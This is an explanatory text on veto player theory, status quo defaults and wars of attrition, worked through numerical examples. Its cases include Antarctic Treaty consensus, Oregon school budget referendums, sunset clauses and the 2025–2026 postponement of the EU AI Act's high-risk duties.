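| How much the member likes the proposal | Payoff from supporting | Immediate payoff from vetoing | Response |
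|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.25 | Supports |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.55 | Stands aside, though in favour |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | Stands aside, though opposed |
| −2 | −2.5 | 0.75 | Vetoes, unless this would cost it at least 0.75 in future cooperation |

A proposal can therefore pass although nobody supports it and several members dislike it. In Tsebelis's theory, a veto player never accepts a change that leaves it worse off than the status quo, whereas here a member may accept one because blocking it would be even worse for that member.

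The proposer can also ask for less. Each member will let demands pass up to some limit, and the lowest of these limits applies to the whole group. If one member will tolerate a demand of 0.4 and twenty others will reluctantly tolerate 0.5, the group's limit is 0.4, and it would still be 0.4 if the twenty were enthusiastic. The party that wanted a plastic bag charge of 3p limited its coalition in the same way.

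The freedom to ask for less can weaken a proposer's bargaining position. Suppose two members take turns to propose, casting a veto lowers a member's own payoff by 0.5, and payoffs in the next round count for 80% as much as payoffs now. If a veto would lead to nothing but empty resolutions from then on, the responding member will accept demands of up to 0.9, because its own turn to make demands comes next. But after a veto, the next proposer would do better with a modest demand of up to 0.5, which the other member would accept, than with an empty resolution. Both members can foresee this, so the threat of empty resolutions is not credible, and neither member would accept a demand of 0.9 because of it.

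Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 working papers that proposed either revising an existing arrangement or creating a new one, out of 1,595 that governments submitted to Antarctic Treaty meetings from 1991 to 2025. The meetings immediately adopted 80% of the 276 revisions but only 38% of the new proposals. The gap fell from 42 percentage points to 28 after they adjusted for the period, the route through the agenda and whether the proposal concerned a particular site.

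Much of this gap is a difference in timing. Among proposals that sought a formal decision and that the researchers could follow for long enough, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals succeeded within two meetings. After adjustment, the gap at that point was about 10 points, and under two other ways of classifying the papers it could have been zero. Few new proposals failed outright. The records list 7% as not agreed, while meetings postponed or referred 30% and agreed to another 24% without adopting a formal instrument.

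The comparison cannot show that vetoes caused the gap, because every paper faced the same consensus rule and there is no group of proposals without vetoes. Many revisions were updates to site management plans that the treaty requires governments to review on a schedule. New proposals may be broader or set precedents, and a government can only propose to revise something that has already passed. Van Elteren and Kleshnina also noticed the pattern while looking at the records, so they are not an independent test of the model.

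The effect of a veto is easier to see in individual proposals. In 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, and the committee could not recommend it. China still opposed the protection in 2025, but that year it co-sponsored a revised plan for a single penguin colony, which passed. Supporters of a protected area in the Ross Sea repeatedly changed their proposal from 2012 to meet Chinese and Russian concerns, and won agreement in 2016. Supporters of protected areas in East Antarctica had cut their plan from seven areas to three by 2015, but it was still a draft ten years later. Even adoption does not guarantee change. The treaty meetings adopted measures on tourism insurance and environmental liability in 2004 and 2005, which have still not come into force because some governments have yet to approve them.

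### Are the tests measuring vetoes?

Ganghof thinks researchers can almost always find a set of veto players to fit the outcome. He cites a study of pension reform in which the British government made large concessions despite its secure majority. The study's author explained the concessions by treating parts of the government as separate veto players. Published indices include from two to ten kinds of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so one of them will probably correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain.

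Tsebelis can answer that his counting rules are fixed in advance, which limits a researcher's freedom, but mistakes are still possible. For example, the Australian Senate can reject money bills but not amend them, yet Tsebelis and Money wrote that it cannot veto them.

Veto players' preferences are harder to determine than their number. After the United States cut its income tax rates in 1986, many other countries followed, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found smaller cuts where there was more than one veto player. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did, which Tsebelis took as a sign that single-party governments can adapt quickly. Ganghof argues that left-wing parties wanted the cuts because finance ministers had changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve. If so, other veto players in the same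 countries had probably changed their minds too, and the number of veto players should not have mattered. Australia fits his account, because the Senate could have stopped the cuts and did not.

Inferring what parties want from how they vote, and then using this to explain the votes, is circular. Angelova and colleagues avoided this by taking the parties' positions from their election manifestos. But a general left–right score reveals little about what a party wants on a specific issue such as corporate tax. Ganghof doubts that such tests could ever refute the theory, since researchers who found no effect could blame the scale. Angelova and colleagues did something similar when they found no effect across all governments and questioned which parties held vetoes. They had good reason to, because Kaare Strøm and others had already raised the same doubt.

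Strøm argues that a small party in an oversized coalition can make only a weak threat to leave, because it would lose its ministries and the government would survive. Tsebelis replies that a prime minister who brings in a party without needing its votes must have some political reason to keep it satisfied. The results for oversized coalitions favour Strøm. The threat is more serious in minimal winning cabinets, and *Constraining Ministerial Power*, a study of 20 rich countries between 1973 and 2000, provides evidence that veto players limited how far ministers could shift unemployment insurance and job protection towards their own party's goals.

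Under a minority government, an opposition party may hold a veto that the theory leaves out. Suppose the charge for a plastic bag is 1p, a minority government wants 2p, and the opposition party whose votes it needs wants 5p. If the opposition cares only about the charge, it will accept 2p as an improvement. Tsebelis therefore thinks that a minority government in the middle of the political range can usually get its way.

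But voters may give the government all the credit for a new law. Ganghof represents this with a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a party will accept in a new policy, divided by the status quo's distance from that ideal. Suppose today's charge is 1p and the opposition's ideal is 5p. With a ratio of 0.6, the opposition will accept only charges within 2.4p of its ideal, so the government must offer at least 2.6p. A government that wanted 1.5p would rather keep the present charge, and nothing would pass, although both parties want a higher one. Researchers who counted the opposition parties that supported minority governments as veto players found that their model fitted the evidence considerably better.

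Tsebelis also leaves out the possibility that parties trade across issues. Ganghof points out that Tsebelis also assumes every party gives every issue equal weight, although a party that cares mostly about farm subsidies can easily give way on rail fares to a partner that cares mostly about those. The best reply is that trading evidently has limits, because the most divided minimal winning cabinets still introduced about a third fewer reforms than the most united ones, whatever deals their parties made.

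Finally, a policy may stay the same because people are content with it. Tsebelis accepts this, and his prediction that countries with flexible constitutions will vary widely depends on it. Angelova and colleagues partly addressed the problem by accounting for recessions and for how much a government differed from its predecessors. Consensus bodies are harder to judge, because members who stand aside leave no record of their reasons. A researcher who finds few changes in such a body needs evidence of what members proposed and who objected before concluding that someone blocked other changes.

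### When more vetoes help reform

Economic reform in formerly communist countries seems to contradict the theory. Joel Hellman found in 1998 that governments with more parties made larger changes. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, by Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky (2010), explained how this could happen. Some groups profit most when reform stops halfway. For example, a trader who can buy oil at a low state price and sell it abroad at the market price wants free exports but not free prices at home. Gehlbach and Malesky argued that additional veto players can weaken such groups, and they found support for this in data on post-communist countries.

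Suppose the traders would gain £10 million from an exemption that lets them keep their cheap oil, and winning over each veto player costs them £4 million. With one or two veto players, the exemption is worth buying. With three, it would cost £12 million, so the traders give up and the full reform goes ahead.

The argument is consistent with veto player theory as long as the traders need a new decision. If the half-finished reform is already law, they need only one veto player to block changes to it, and each additional player gives them another chance to find an ally. Whether more vetoes help reformers depends partly on how far the reform has already gone.

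### The case for vetoes

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, sets out the classic argument for requiring wide agreement. When a few members can decide for a whole group, they will often make decisions that harm the others. Requiring more consent reduces this harm, but decisions then take more time and effort to reach. Buchanan and Tullock proposed choosing the rule that minimizes the sum of the two burdens.

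Suppose five households share a private road and must choose a rule for spending money on it. For each household, the expected costs per year might look like this:

| Households that must agree | Harm from decisions it opposed | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £800 | £10 | £810 |
| 2 | £500 | £30 | £530 |
| 3 | £250 | £80 | £330 |
| 4 | £100 | £180 | £280 |
| 5 | £0 | £450 | £450 |

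The best rule here is four votes out of five. Unanimity protects everyone, but it would let one household hold up every repair until the others paid it to agree. Suppose instead that the households are deciding whether to sell the road, and a bad decision would do ten times as much harm. Requiring four votes would then cost £1,180, while unanimity would still cost £450, so each household should have a veto. The same group can sensibly use a majority for routine matters and unanimity for those that could ruin someone.

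The calculation depends on correctly estimating what happens while the households argue. If potholes damage every car, that damage is part of the cost of reaching decisions, and including it lowers the majority that the best rule requires. Unanimity prevents harmful new decisions but does not help households that the present arrangement already harms.

No higher authority can make countries obey a decision they reject, which gives them a further reason to insist on vetoes. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite work by Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, who showed that unanimity may be the only rule that members of an international organisation will respect.

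A veto can also improve proposals. *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015) models an outside group that wants a policy changed and can spend money to make its proposal better, for example by finding savings that benefit everyone. Each player values a policy at its quality minus the square of its distance from that player's ideal. Suppose a minister's ideal is 0, the group's is 3, and each unit of quality costs the group 2.

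If the minister decides alone, the policy starts at 0 with no added quality. The group does best by proposing 1.5 with a quality of 2.25, which is just enough to make up for the distance, so the minister accepts but is no better off. If there is also a veto player whose ideal is −1 and who has kept the policy at −1, this player demands more quality in return for a move. The group's best proposal is then 1 with a quality of 4, which the veto player is just willing to accept. The minister values this proposal at 3, compared with 0 when deciding alone.

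The minister gains only because the group dislikes the status quo enough to put effort into developing a better proposal. If the group's ideal were also −1, it would propose nothing, the veto player would keep the policy at −1, and the minister would be worse off than without the veto. Hirsch and Shotts apply the model to the filibuster in the US Senate, whose defenders say that it encourages deliberation and whose critics say that it lets a minority obstruct. Either side can be right, depending on how much the people with ideas for change dislike the status quo and how good they are at developing alternatives.

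Vetoes also make promises more believable. A company deciding whether to build a power station wants to know that the next government will not confiscate it or rewrite its contract. Ganghof describes the argument that many veto players encourage investment because they make such reversals difficult. He notes, in discussing central banks, that the number of veto players matters only if their aims differ from those the rule protects. The same applies to investment. If five parties hold vetoes but all want to confiscate power stations, an investor has no security.

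The rules of elections need similar protection, because those in power can benefit from changing them. In France, an ordinary law can change the voting system. The government replaced it with proportional representation in 1985, and a new majority changed it back the following year. Slovenia requires a two-thirds majority for such a change. Greece lets a smaller majority change the system, but unless two thirds of parliament agree, the new rules apply only from the election after next. A Greek government without that much support must therefore face the voters once under the old rules before it can benefit from the new ones.

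## How the default shapes what can be agreed

Suppose a school superintendent wants the largest budget possible, but the district's voters must approve it in a referendum. If they reject it, the district gets an amount fixed by law. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed that the worse this default is for voters, the larger the budget the superintendent can get them to approve.

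Suppose the middle voter's ideal budget is $5 million. If the default is $1 million, this voter will accept anything up to $9 million, since both amounts are $4 million from the ideal. If the default is $4 million, the voter will accept only up to $6 million.

| Default | Largest budget the superintendent can get |
|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million |
| $1 million | $9 million |
| $4 million | $6 million |
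| $5 million | $5 million |
| $7 million | $7 million |

In the last row the voter would like a cut, but the superintendent never proposes one.

As the default becomes more acceptable to those who can refuse a proposal, power shifts to them from the proposer. Raising the default budget from $1 million to $4 million lowers the final budget by $3 million. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the superintendent can levy some tax without their approval.

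The superintendent's power also depends on no one else being able to make a proposal. If anyone could put a rival budget on the ballot, $5 million would beat every alternative, whatever the default.

The same reasoning applies to a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will pay for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer cannot change the default, but a highway department can change it by neglecting its bridges.

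Proposers can also try to change what the voter wants, a possibility that *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden 2023) adds to the model. Suppose the voter's ideal is equally likely to be $4 million above the default or $4 million below it, and the voter doesn't know which. On average this voter wants no change and so refuses any increase. If the superintendent pays for a study that reveals which it is, there is an even chance that the voter will accept an increase of up to $8 million. A study doesn't help the superintendent when the voter certainly wants some increase and is unsure only how much, because the superintendent can already get twice the average ideal increase.

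### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's rules came close to the model. The law let each district levy a set amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. For many districts this amount was little or nothing. Because districts in the 1970s could not change what they had spent in 1916, the differences in this amount between districts made a good test of the model.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 school districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to open its schools. Districts with a default just below this amount proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts with a default just above it. Failed votes did close the schools in some districts for several months.

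The rest of the pattern fits the theory less well. Above $211, a better default should have led to lower proposals, as in the table. Ladha and colleagues' estimates imply instead that a 10% higher default went with proposals almost 2% higher. This does not refute the theory, because a version of the model in which superintendents cannot predict turnout allows either result. But the evidence for the theory comes from the threat of closure, and much less from ordinary differences between defaults.

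Voters also seem to have thought the default was worse than it was. State aid averaged $229 per student, enough to keep most schools open without a successful vote, yet people voted almost as if it did not exist. A proposer can therefore gain when voters mistakenly believe the default is bad.

Of the 111 districts, 42 lost the first vote, although a superintendent who knew exactly what voters wanted would have won every vote narrowly. Sixteen of the 42 proposed the same amount again and three asked for more. All 42 eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggest that superintendents expected more supporters to turn out as closure came nearer. In a Michigan district that rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, more women with school-age children voted the second time.

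From 1987 to 1990, Oregon's default let a district whose voters rejected a budget keep at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited what superintendents could get by threatening voters with the default. This is better evidence than the 1971 comparison because the rule changed for districts that had previously faced very low defaults.

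Those who hold this power do not always use it. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) covers 544 school districts in New York State. Large districts behaved more like the superintendent in the model, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted.

### Today's agreement is tomorrow's default

When a new policy stays in force until someone changes it, accepting it also sets the default for the next negotiation. So the party that wanted a bag charge of 8p might turn down a rise from 1p to 3p and hold out for 4.9p next year.

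A party can have the same reason to refuse when circumstances change. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) gives the example of government spending in a recession. An *endogenous status quo* is one the players' last decision created. Suppose spending is low when a one-year recession begins, and a normal year follows. High spending would be worth 4 to the left and 2 to the right during the recession, and 3 to the left and −3 to the right in the normal year.

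Both parties would like high spending this year. But the left would veto any return to low spending next year, so the right would gain 2 and then lose 3. The right therefore refuses the increase, and both parties miss this year's benefit. If the increase expired automatically after a year, the right would agree to it.

Each side's caution also gives the other a reason to be more cautious. If the right expects the left to defend high spending for years, the right has more reason to block an increase now. Low spending then lasts longer, which gives the left more reason to fight any cut. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, two players want different policies about a third of the time but vote differently more than three quarters of the time. The published version of their paper (2016) shows that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about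 the future.

A player who can always change a policy back need not fear that agreeing to it will make it permanent. Under simple majority, for example, the middle member of a legislature can agree to high spending in a recession and cut it the following year. Vetoes can block such a reversal, so they make players less willing to consent to a change as well as requiring more of them to consent. However, Dziuda and Loeper allow only two policies and no side payments, whereas real parties can often find a compromise or agree to something temporary.

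Rules that favour one policy can backfire for the same reason. In the US Congress, some increases in the deficit need 60 Senate votes, while a simple majority can reduce it. Dziuda and Loeper analyse an example of a three-member committee in which one policy, say high spending, would be in force 69% of the time under simple majority. They then require a unanimous vote to adopt high spending but only a majority to end it. This would cut the figure to 55% if members voted on each year's merits, but the figure rises above 99% when they think ahead. The middle member refuses to end high spending, even in years when a cut would be sensible, because restoring it would need everyone's consent.

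More than half of American federal spending is *mandatory*, meaning it continues until Congress changes the law. About a third is *discretionary* and falls to zero unless Congress approves it again. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, in *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending*, find that mandatory spending can benefit both parties, although Dziuda and Loeper's argument implies that it should cause more trouble. In their model, two parties divide a budget between a programme that benefits everyone and money for their own supporters. If the programme ends without an agreement, the party in power can threaten the other with losing it, as the superintendent threatened Oregon's voters. If it continues by default, the party out of power can protect it, and spending on it is higher. Both parties prefer mandatory spending in advance if they are patient, don't disagree much and expect power to change hands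 often.

The two results differ largely because in the recession example the best policy changes from year to year, while in the programme example the main danger is that whoever holds power will exploit it. Many governments face both problems. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) model a programme whose value changes over time and find that purely mandatory and purely discretionary budgets both typically waste money. Programmes that adjust to conditions, or expire on a set date, can do better.

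### When nobody knows who will win

A majority can also reject a reform that would benefit a majority. Suppose 51 of 100 voters would gain 0.2 each from a reform and the other 49 would lose 0.2 each. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass 51 to 49.

Now suppose two of the winners cannot tell in advance that they will win. The other 49 winners know they will gain and vote yes. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each therefore expects to lose about 0.18, because (2 × 0.2 − 49 × 0.2)/51 ≈ −0.18. All 51 vote no, and the reform fails.

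Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) make this argument in *Resistance to Reform*. The voters in their model are rational and risk-neutral, and they know exactly how many people will gain. None of them has a status quo bias in the psychological sense of a tendency to prefer things as they are.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose ten voters know they will gain 0.3 each. Of the other 90, twenty will also gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each expects a small gain of about 0.015, so all 100 vote yes, although 70 of them will lose. Once the reform is in force, the losers find out who they are and can vote to repeal it. If voters reject a reform, nobody learns which group they would have been in, so a second vote goes the same way. Over time, this difference favours the status quo.

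The winners could promise to compensate the losers. In the first example, the winners gain 10.2 in total and the losers lose 9.8, so the gains are just enough to cover the losses. Under majority rule, however, the 51 winners could cancel the payments after the reform passed. Giving the losers a veto would make the promise more believable, as long as the payments continued by default.

Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. Antonio Ciccone offers another explanation for this change in a 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform*. A reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it, and they then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it at the start with full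 knowledge of its effects. So the later support of business does not prove that uncertainty caused the earlier opposition.

Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, argues that favouring the status quo can stop a society from learning whether an innovation works, and explores policies that give the new treatment to some people while others keep the old one. In the example with 51 winners, however, the undecided voters would reject such a trial too. If it identified the two remaining winners, the reform would pass, and each undecided voter expects to lose from that. A trial helps more when people are unsure whether the reform works at all, since bad results would then stop it.

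### The rule stays and its effects change

The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the idea of policy drift to explain how American social programmes came to protect people less even though opponents had repealed few of them. The programmes' rules stayed much the same while the risks facing workers and families changed.

Drift can give a veto player a change it could not win openly. Suppose a benefit is £100 a week and prices rise by 3% a year. After ten years, £100 buys what £74 used to. A party that wants to cut the benefit's real value by a quarter only needs to refuse every increase. If the law raises the benefit in line with prices, the same party has to persuade every other veto player to agree to a cut.

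Indexing of this kind changes the default from a fixed rule to something closer to a fixed effect. Dziuda and Loeper note that many countries link benefits to inflation, and that Sweden and France also link pensions to life expectancy. The choice of index matters, as Oregon's defaults show. At Oregon's 6% a year, each dollar of a district's 1916 base grew to about $25 by 1971, but a base of zero stayed at zero. The default that replaced it in 1987 guaranteed the previous year's spending without adjusting for inflation. With prices rising by 4% a year, a district that fell back on it would lose almost 4% of its buying power, which restored a little of the superintendent's leverage.

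### Postponing the AI Act

Without new legislation, the EU's duties for high-risk AI would have started on 2 August 2026, so the default was a change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That left a little over eight months for the Parliament and the Council to approve the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and for the EU to publish it.

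The talks were still going on in May. A seller of compliance kits warned customers, in *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), that 2 August was still binding and that they should not count on a postponement. A default can therefore impose costs before it takes effect, because careful companies prepare for it. The approved amendment reached the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, "at the very last minute", as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* puts it.

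The new start date of 2 December 2027 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to European Outdoor Group's *AI Omnibus Act enters into force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the same dates. Parliament and the Council could amend the proposal, whereas Oregon's voters could not amend a school budget, so the matching dates may not reflect an agenda setter's power.

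The deadline put pressure on those who wanted a postponement. Anyone content with the original date could wait, or ask for something in return. Suppose one institution wanted a six-month delay and the other wanted 16 months. If the duties would otherwise start on time, the first would accept any delay up to 12 months. If the default had instead been a two-year delay, the second would have refused anything shorter than eight months.

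The actual delay for stand-alone systems was 16 months. If both institutions judged the amendment only by the length of the delay, each must have wanted at least eight months. But the amendment also contained other measures, including the ban on non-consensual intimate images. An institution that wanted a delay of less than eight months might have accepted 16 in return for the ban. The dates are consistent with such a trade, but also with both institutions having wanted the ban anyway.

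If the deadline had passed without a postponement, Parliament and the Council could still have suspended the duties after they started. But by then some companies would already have paid to comply. Those companies would have had less to gain from a delay, or even a reason to oppose one that helped slower competitors.

The postponement also created a new default. If Parliament and the Council do nothing more, the duties will start in December 2027, and anyone who wants a further delay must again win the consent of both. This made the amendment safer for supporters of the duties to accept than a repeal, after which they would have needed everyone's consent to restore the duties. They still risk another postponement.

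### Sunset clauses and silence as consent

A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless the players renew it. Britain's income tax, for example, needs Parliament's approval every year. In 2011, twenty-four American states had laws that automatically closed certain public bodies unless the legislature kept them. Dziuda and Loeper favour sunset clauses because players can then agree to a temporary measure without giving up their position in the next negotiation.

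Romer and Rosenthal warned in 1978 that sunset clauses could do the opposite of what their supporters wanted. Congress was then considering a bill to review every federal programme from zero at least every five years, mainly to get rid of wasteful ones. Suppose a legislature wants to spend $5 million on a programme and already does. If the programme continues by default, an agency that wants more money can't get it. If the programme expires, the agency can hold out for up to $10 million because the default is zero.

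Whether a sunset clause helps therefore depends on what happens when the rule expires and on who drafts the renewal. In the recession example, expiry restores low spending, which both parties can accept, but when a school budget expires, the schools close. A clause that brings back the previous rule, or continues the budget at last year's level, gives the proposer less to threaten with. Returning to a fixed default can also be a mistake if conditions have changed permanently. Dziuda and Loeper find that the best default may have to depend on the state of the economy.

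Treating *silence as consent* changes the default so that a new proposal takes effect unless someone objects by a deadline. Antarctic meetings use this method for management plans at protected sites. Once a meeting has adopted a plan, it takes effect unless a government objects or asks for more time within 90 days. The stalled measures on tourism insurance and environmental liability, by contrast, need each government's express approval.

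Suppose ten governments all like a plan, and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing the paperwork to approve it within a year. If all ten must formally approve, the chance that the plan takes effect that year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If silence counts as consent, the plan is certain to take effect.

The danger is that silence may not mean agreement. If one of the ten members opposes the plan but has a 10% chance of missing the deadline, the plan has a 10% chance of taking effect despite that member's opposition, compared with no chance under express approval. A government may also stay quiet to avoid the consequences of objecting. The rule rewards proposers who send out long documents just before a holiday, and it disadvantages small members with few staff to read them.

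A group can limit this danger by giving members longer to object or by letting any member ask for a full vote. It can also attach a sunset clause to whatever passes without objection, so that a member who missed the first deadline can later refuse to renew it. By then, however, others may have come to depend on the new rule, and letting it expire could be worse than never having adopted it.

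## Wars of attrition: waiting for someone else to bear the cost

Even when every veto player prefers a change to the default, the change may not happen until somebody agrees to pay for it. Ruth, Omar and Lena, for example, are each waiting for one of the others to buy the £300 carpet. The mathematics of this kind of waiting comes from the study of animals.

### Two animals and one prize

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) analyses *displays*, in which two animals threaten each other without touching and the one that carries on longer wins. Two birds, for example, may want a territory too small for both. The prize is the difference between winning and losing, such as the extra chicks a bird could raise there rather than in the next best place. Both birds use up time and energy displaying, whoever wins.

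Suppose winning the prize adds 10 to a bird's payoff and each month of waiting subtracts 1. A population in which every bird gave up after the same fixed time would not be stable. If they all gave up after three months, a bird that stayed slightly longer would always win, with a payoff of 7. If they all stayed for eight months, each would win half the time and have an average payoff of −3, so a bird that left at once would do better.

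In the stable pattern, birds leave at random times. A bird is willing to do this only if staying and leaving are equally good at every moment. Staying another month costs *c* and brings the prize *v* if the rival leaves during that month. The rival's *hazard rate*, meaning its chance per month of giving in if it has not yet done so, must therefore be *c*/*v*, here 10%. Since either bird may leave first, the contest ends at a rate of 2*c*/*v*, or 20% a month, and lasts *v*/(2*c*), or five months, on average. Both birds bear this cost until the contest ends, so their combined cost is 10 on average, equal to the value of the prize.

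Maynard Smith argues that when the prize is a piece of food, its value is only the energy the loser must spend to find another piece like it. This is why, in his account, the birds would not burn all the energy they won and starve.

The length of these contests varies a great deal. With the numbers above, about 18% end within a month and about 14% last more than ten months. Maynard Smith also predicted that animals would not reveal how long they meant to stay, because a rival could take advantage of it. He cites a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish that fits both predictions. The fights varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that each animal in the model picks its leaving time in advance and never revises it, whereas a real animal that saw its rival tiring might hold on.

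The birds can avoid waiting if they can tell which of them arrived first. If the later arrival always leaves at once and the earlier one is always prepared to wait a long time, neither can do better by behaving differently. Each bird wins half its contests without waiting, for an average gain of 5 instead of 0. The opposite convention, in which the earlier arrival leaves, would be just as stable.

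### Who pays to end an inflation

Alesina and Drazen applied the war of attrition to governments that cover part of their spending by printing money. Both sides in their model dislike the status quo, unlike a party that is content with it and can delay until time runs out.

The model begins with a permanent fall in a government's revenue. The government covers a fraction γ of its spending, including interest, through inflation and other harmful taxes, and borrows the rest. Two groups can end this by agreeing to ordinary taxes that balance the budget. The group that gives in pays more than half of these taxes, a share α, and its rival pays 1 − α. Until then, each group pays half of the harmful taxes and also suffers damage equal to θ times the total of those taxes. Poorer people, for example, may have a higher θ because they find it harder to move their savings into assets that keep their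 value. Each group knows its own θ but knows only the range of possible values for its rival's.

Let *B* be the whole bill that taxpayers would face if the reform happened now, and *r* the interest rate. If the rival gives in, a group pays 1 − α of the bill instead of α, so it gains (2α − 1)*B*. Waiting for a year costs it γ*r*(θ + ½)*B* in inflation and other harmful taxes. It also puts off its own tax payments, but the borrowing in the meantime makes the later bill larger. On balance, putting off the payments saves it γ*r*α*B*. The group therefore keeps waiting as long as

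(the rival's chance of giving in this year) × (2α − 1)*B* > γ*r*(θ + ½ − α)*B*

and gives in when the two sides become equal. Since *B* appears on both sides, the size of the debt does not affect the timing.

A group with the highest possible θ gives in at once, because it knows that any other rival will wait at least a little. If nobody gives in, both groups learn that the other's θ is below the maximum. The next highest would have given in a moment later, and so on down the range. *T*(θ), the time at which a group with cost θ gives in, satisfies

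*T*′(θ) = −[*f*(θ)/*F*(θ)] × (2α − 1)/[γ*r*(θ + ½ − α)],

where *F*(θ) is the probability that a group's cost is θ or less and *f*(θ) is the corresponding density. *T* is zero at the highest θ.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25, the interest rate is 5%, and harmful taxes cover half of spending. If the group that gives in pays 75% of the taxes, the solution is *T*(θ) = 20/(θ − 0.25) − 20. The table compares this solution with the one for a 60% share.

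| Group's θ | Years it will wait if the loser pays 75% | Years it will wait if the loser pays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 17.6 |

The reform happens when the group with the higher θ gives in. On average this takes 20 years with the 75% share and 5.6 years with the 60% share.

When the loser pays 75% of the bill, a group with a θ of 0.75 initially faces a rival with a 5% chance per year of giving in. If the rival gives in, the group saves half of the bill, so waiting a year is worth 2.5% of the bill to the group and costs only 1.25%. After 20 years, the only rivals still holding out have a θ below 0.75, and the chance that one gives in has fallen to 2.5% a year. Waiting is then worth 1.25% of the bill, the same as it costs, so the group gives in.

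### Does delay require uncertainty?

A single group that was certain to pay would reform immediately, since waiting would only add to its losses. If the cost of reform were split evenly, the groups would also reform at once, because neither could gain by outlasting the other. Alesina and Drazen argue that there would be no delay either if everyone knew which group had the higher cost of waiting (θ), because that group would expect to lose and would give in at the start. They conclude that delay requires groups that differ and are uncertain about each other's costs.

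A war of attrition can last a long time even when each side knows everything about the other. The two birds are identical and have this knowledge, yet their contest lasts five months on average. The same can happen in the economic model. Suppose the loser pays 75% and everyone knows that θ is 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B. In one equilibrium, A gives in at once. In another, A gives in at a rate of 1.25% a year and B at 3.75%, and the contest lasts 20 years on average. B gives in at the higher rate, although it suffers less from waiting, because A will hold out only if B is likely enough to quit.

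That outcome is so strange that immediate surrender by A seems more likely. In *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Martinelli and Escorza find that known differences between the groups' costs of delay shorten the expected delay, and that accurate shared information may eliminate it. Still, delay requires uncertainty only if one rules out the other equilibria. Alesina and Drazen note that even their model, with private costs, may have equilibria in which the two groups behave differently, but they study only the symmetric one.

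A model can give a single prediction if it allows for groups that will never give in. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li 2026) proves that such stubborn players leave essentially one equilibrium when several people wait for someone to provide something they all want. Alesina and Drazen's model has stubborn groups if θ can be below α − ½, which is 0.25 when the loser pays 75%. If θ ranged from 0.15 to 1.15, one group in ten would be stubborn. Both groups would be stubborn in one country in a hundred, so the reform would never happen there.

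### What prolongs the stalemate

Alesina and Drazen treat α as a measure of political polarization. The more unequal the shares, the more a group gains by outlasting its rival, and the longer both hold out. But Martinelli and Escorza find that more unequal terms can make conflict less likely when one group is known to suffer more from delay.

Higher costs of waiting shorten the stalemate. If every possible θ in the example with the 75% share were 0.25 higher, the average delay would fall from 20 years to 12. Indexing wages and savings to inflation lengthens the stalemate, because it makes inflation easier to live with. Alesina and Drazen add that indexation may also increase inflation, which could offset this effect, and they think the increase was relevant in Israel.

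Greater reliance on harmful taxes also brings the reform forward. If these taxes covered all of the government's spending instead of half, every waiting time in the table would halve. Alesina and Drazen suggest that this may be why hyperinflations are easier to stop than high inflation. Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli argued in 1993 that a crisis can therefore leave people better off. In the example, people would end up no better or worse off, because each group would suffer twice the harmful taxes relative to the bill for half the time. The delay would have to shrink by more than half for them to gain.

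Inequality can lengthen or shorten the delay. Alesina and Drazen show that greater inequality can lengthen it if poorer groups suffer more from inflation and neither side knows exactly how rich the other is. Each group then has more reason to hope that its rival is poor and will soon give in. But if the inequality is obvious, both groups know who is weaker, and the delay may disappear. In either case, the poorer group gives in first and pays the larger share.

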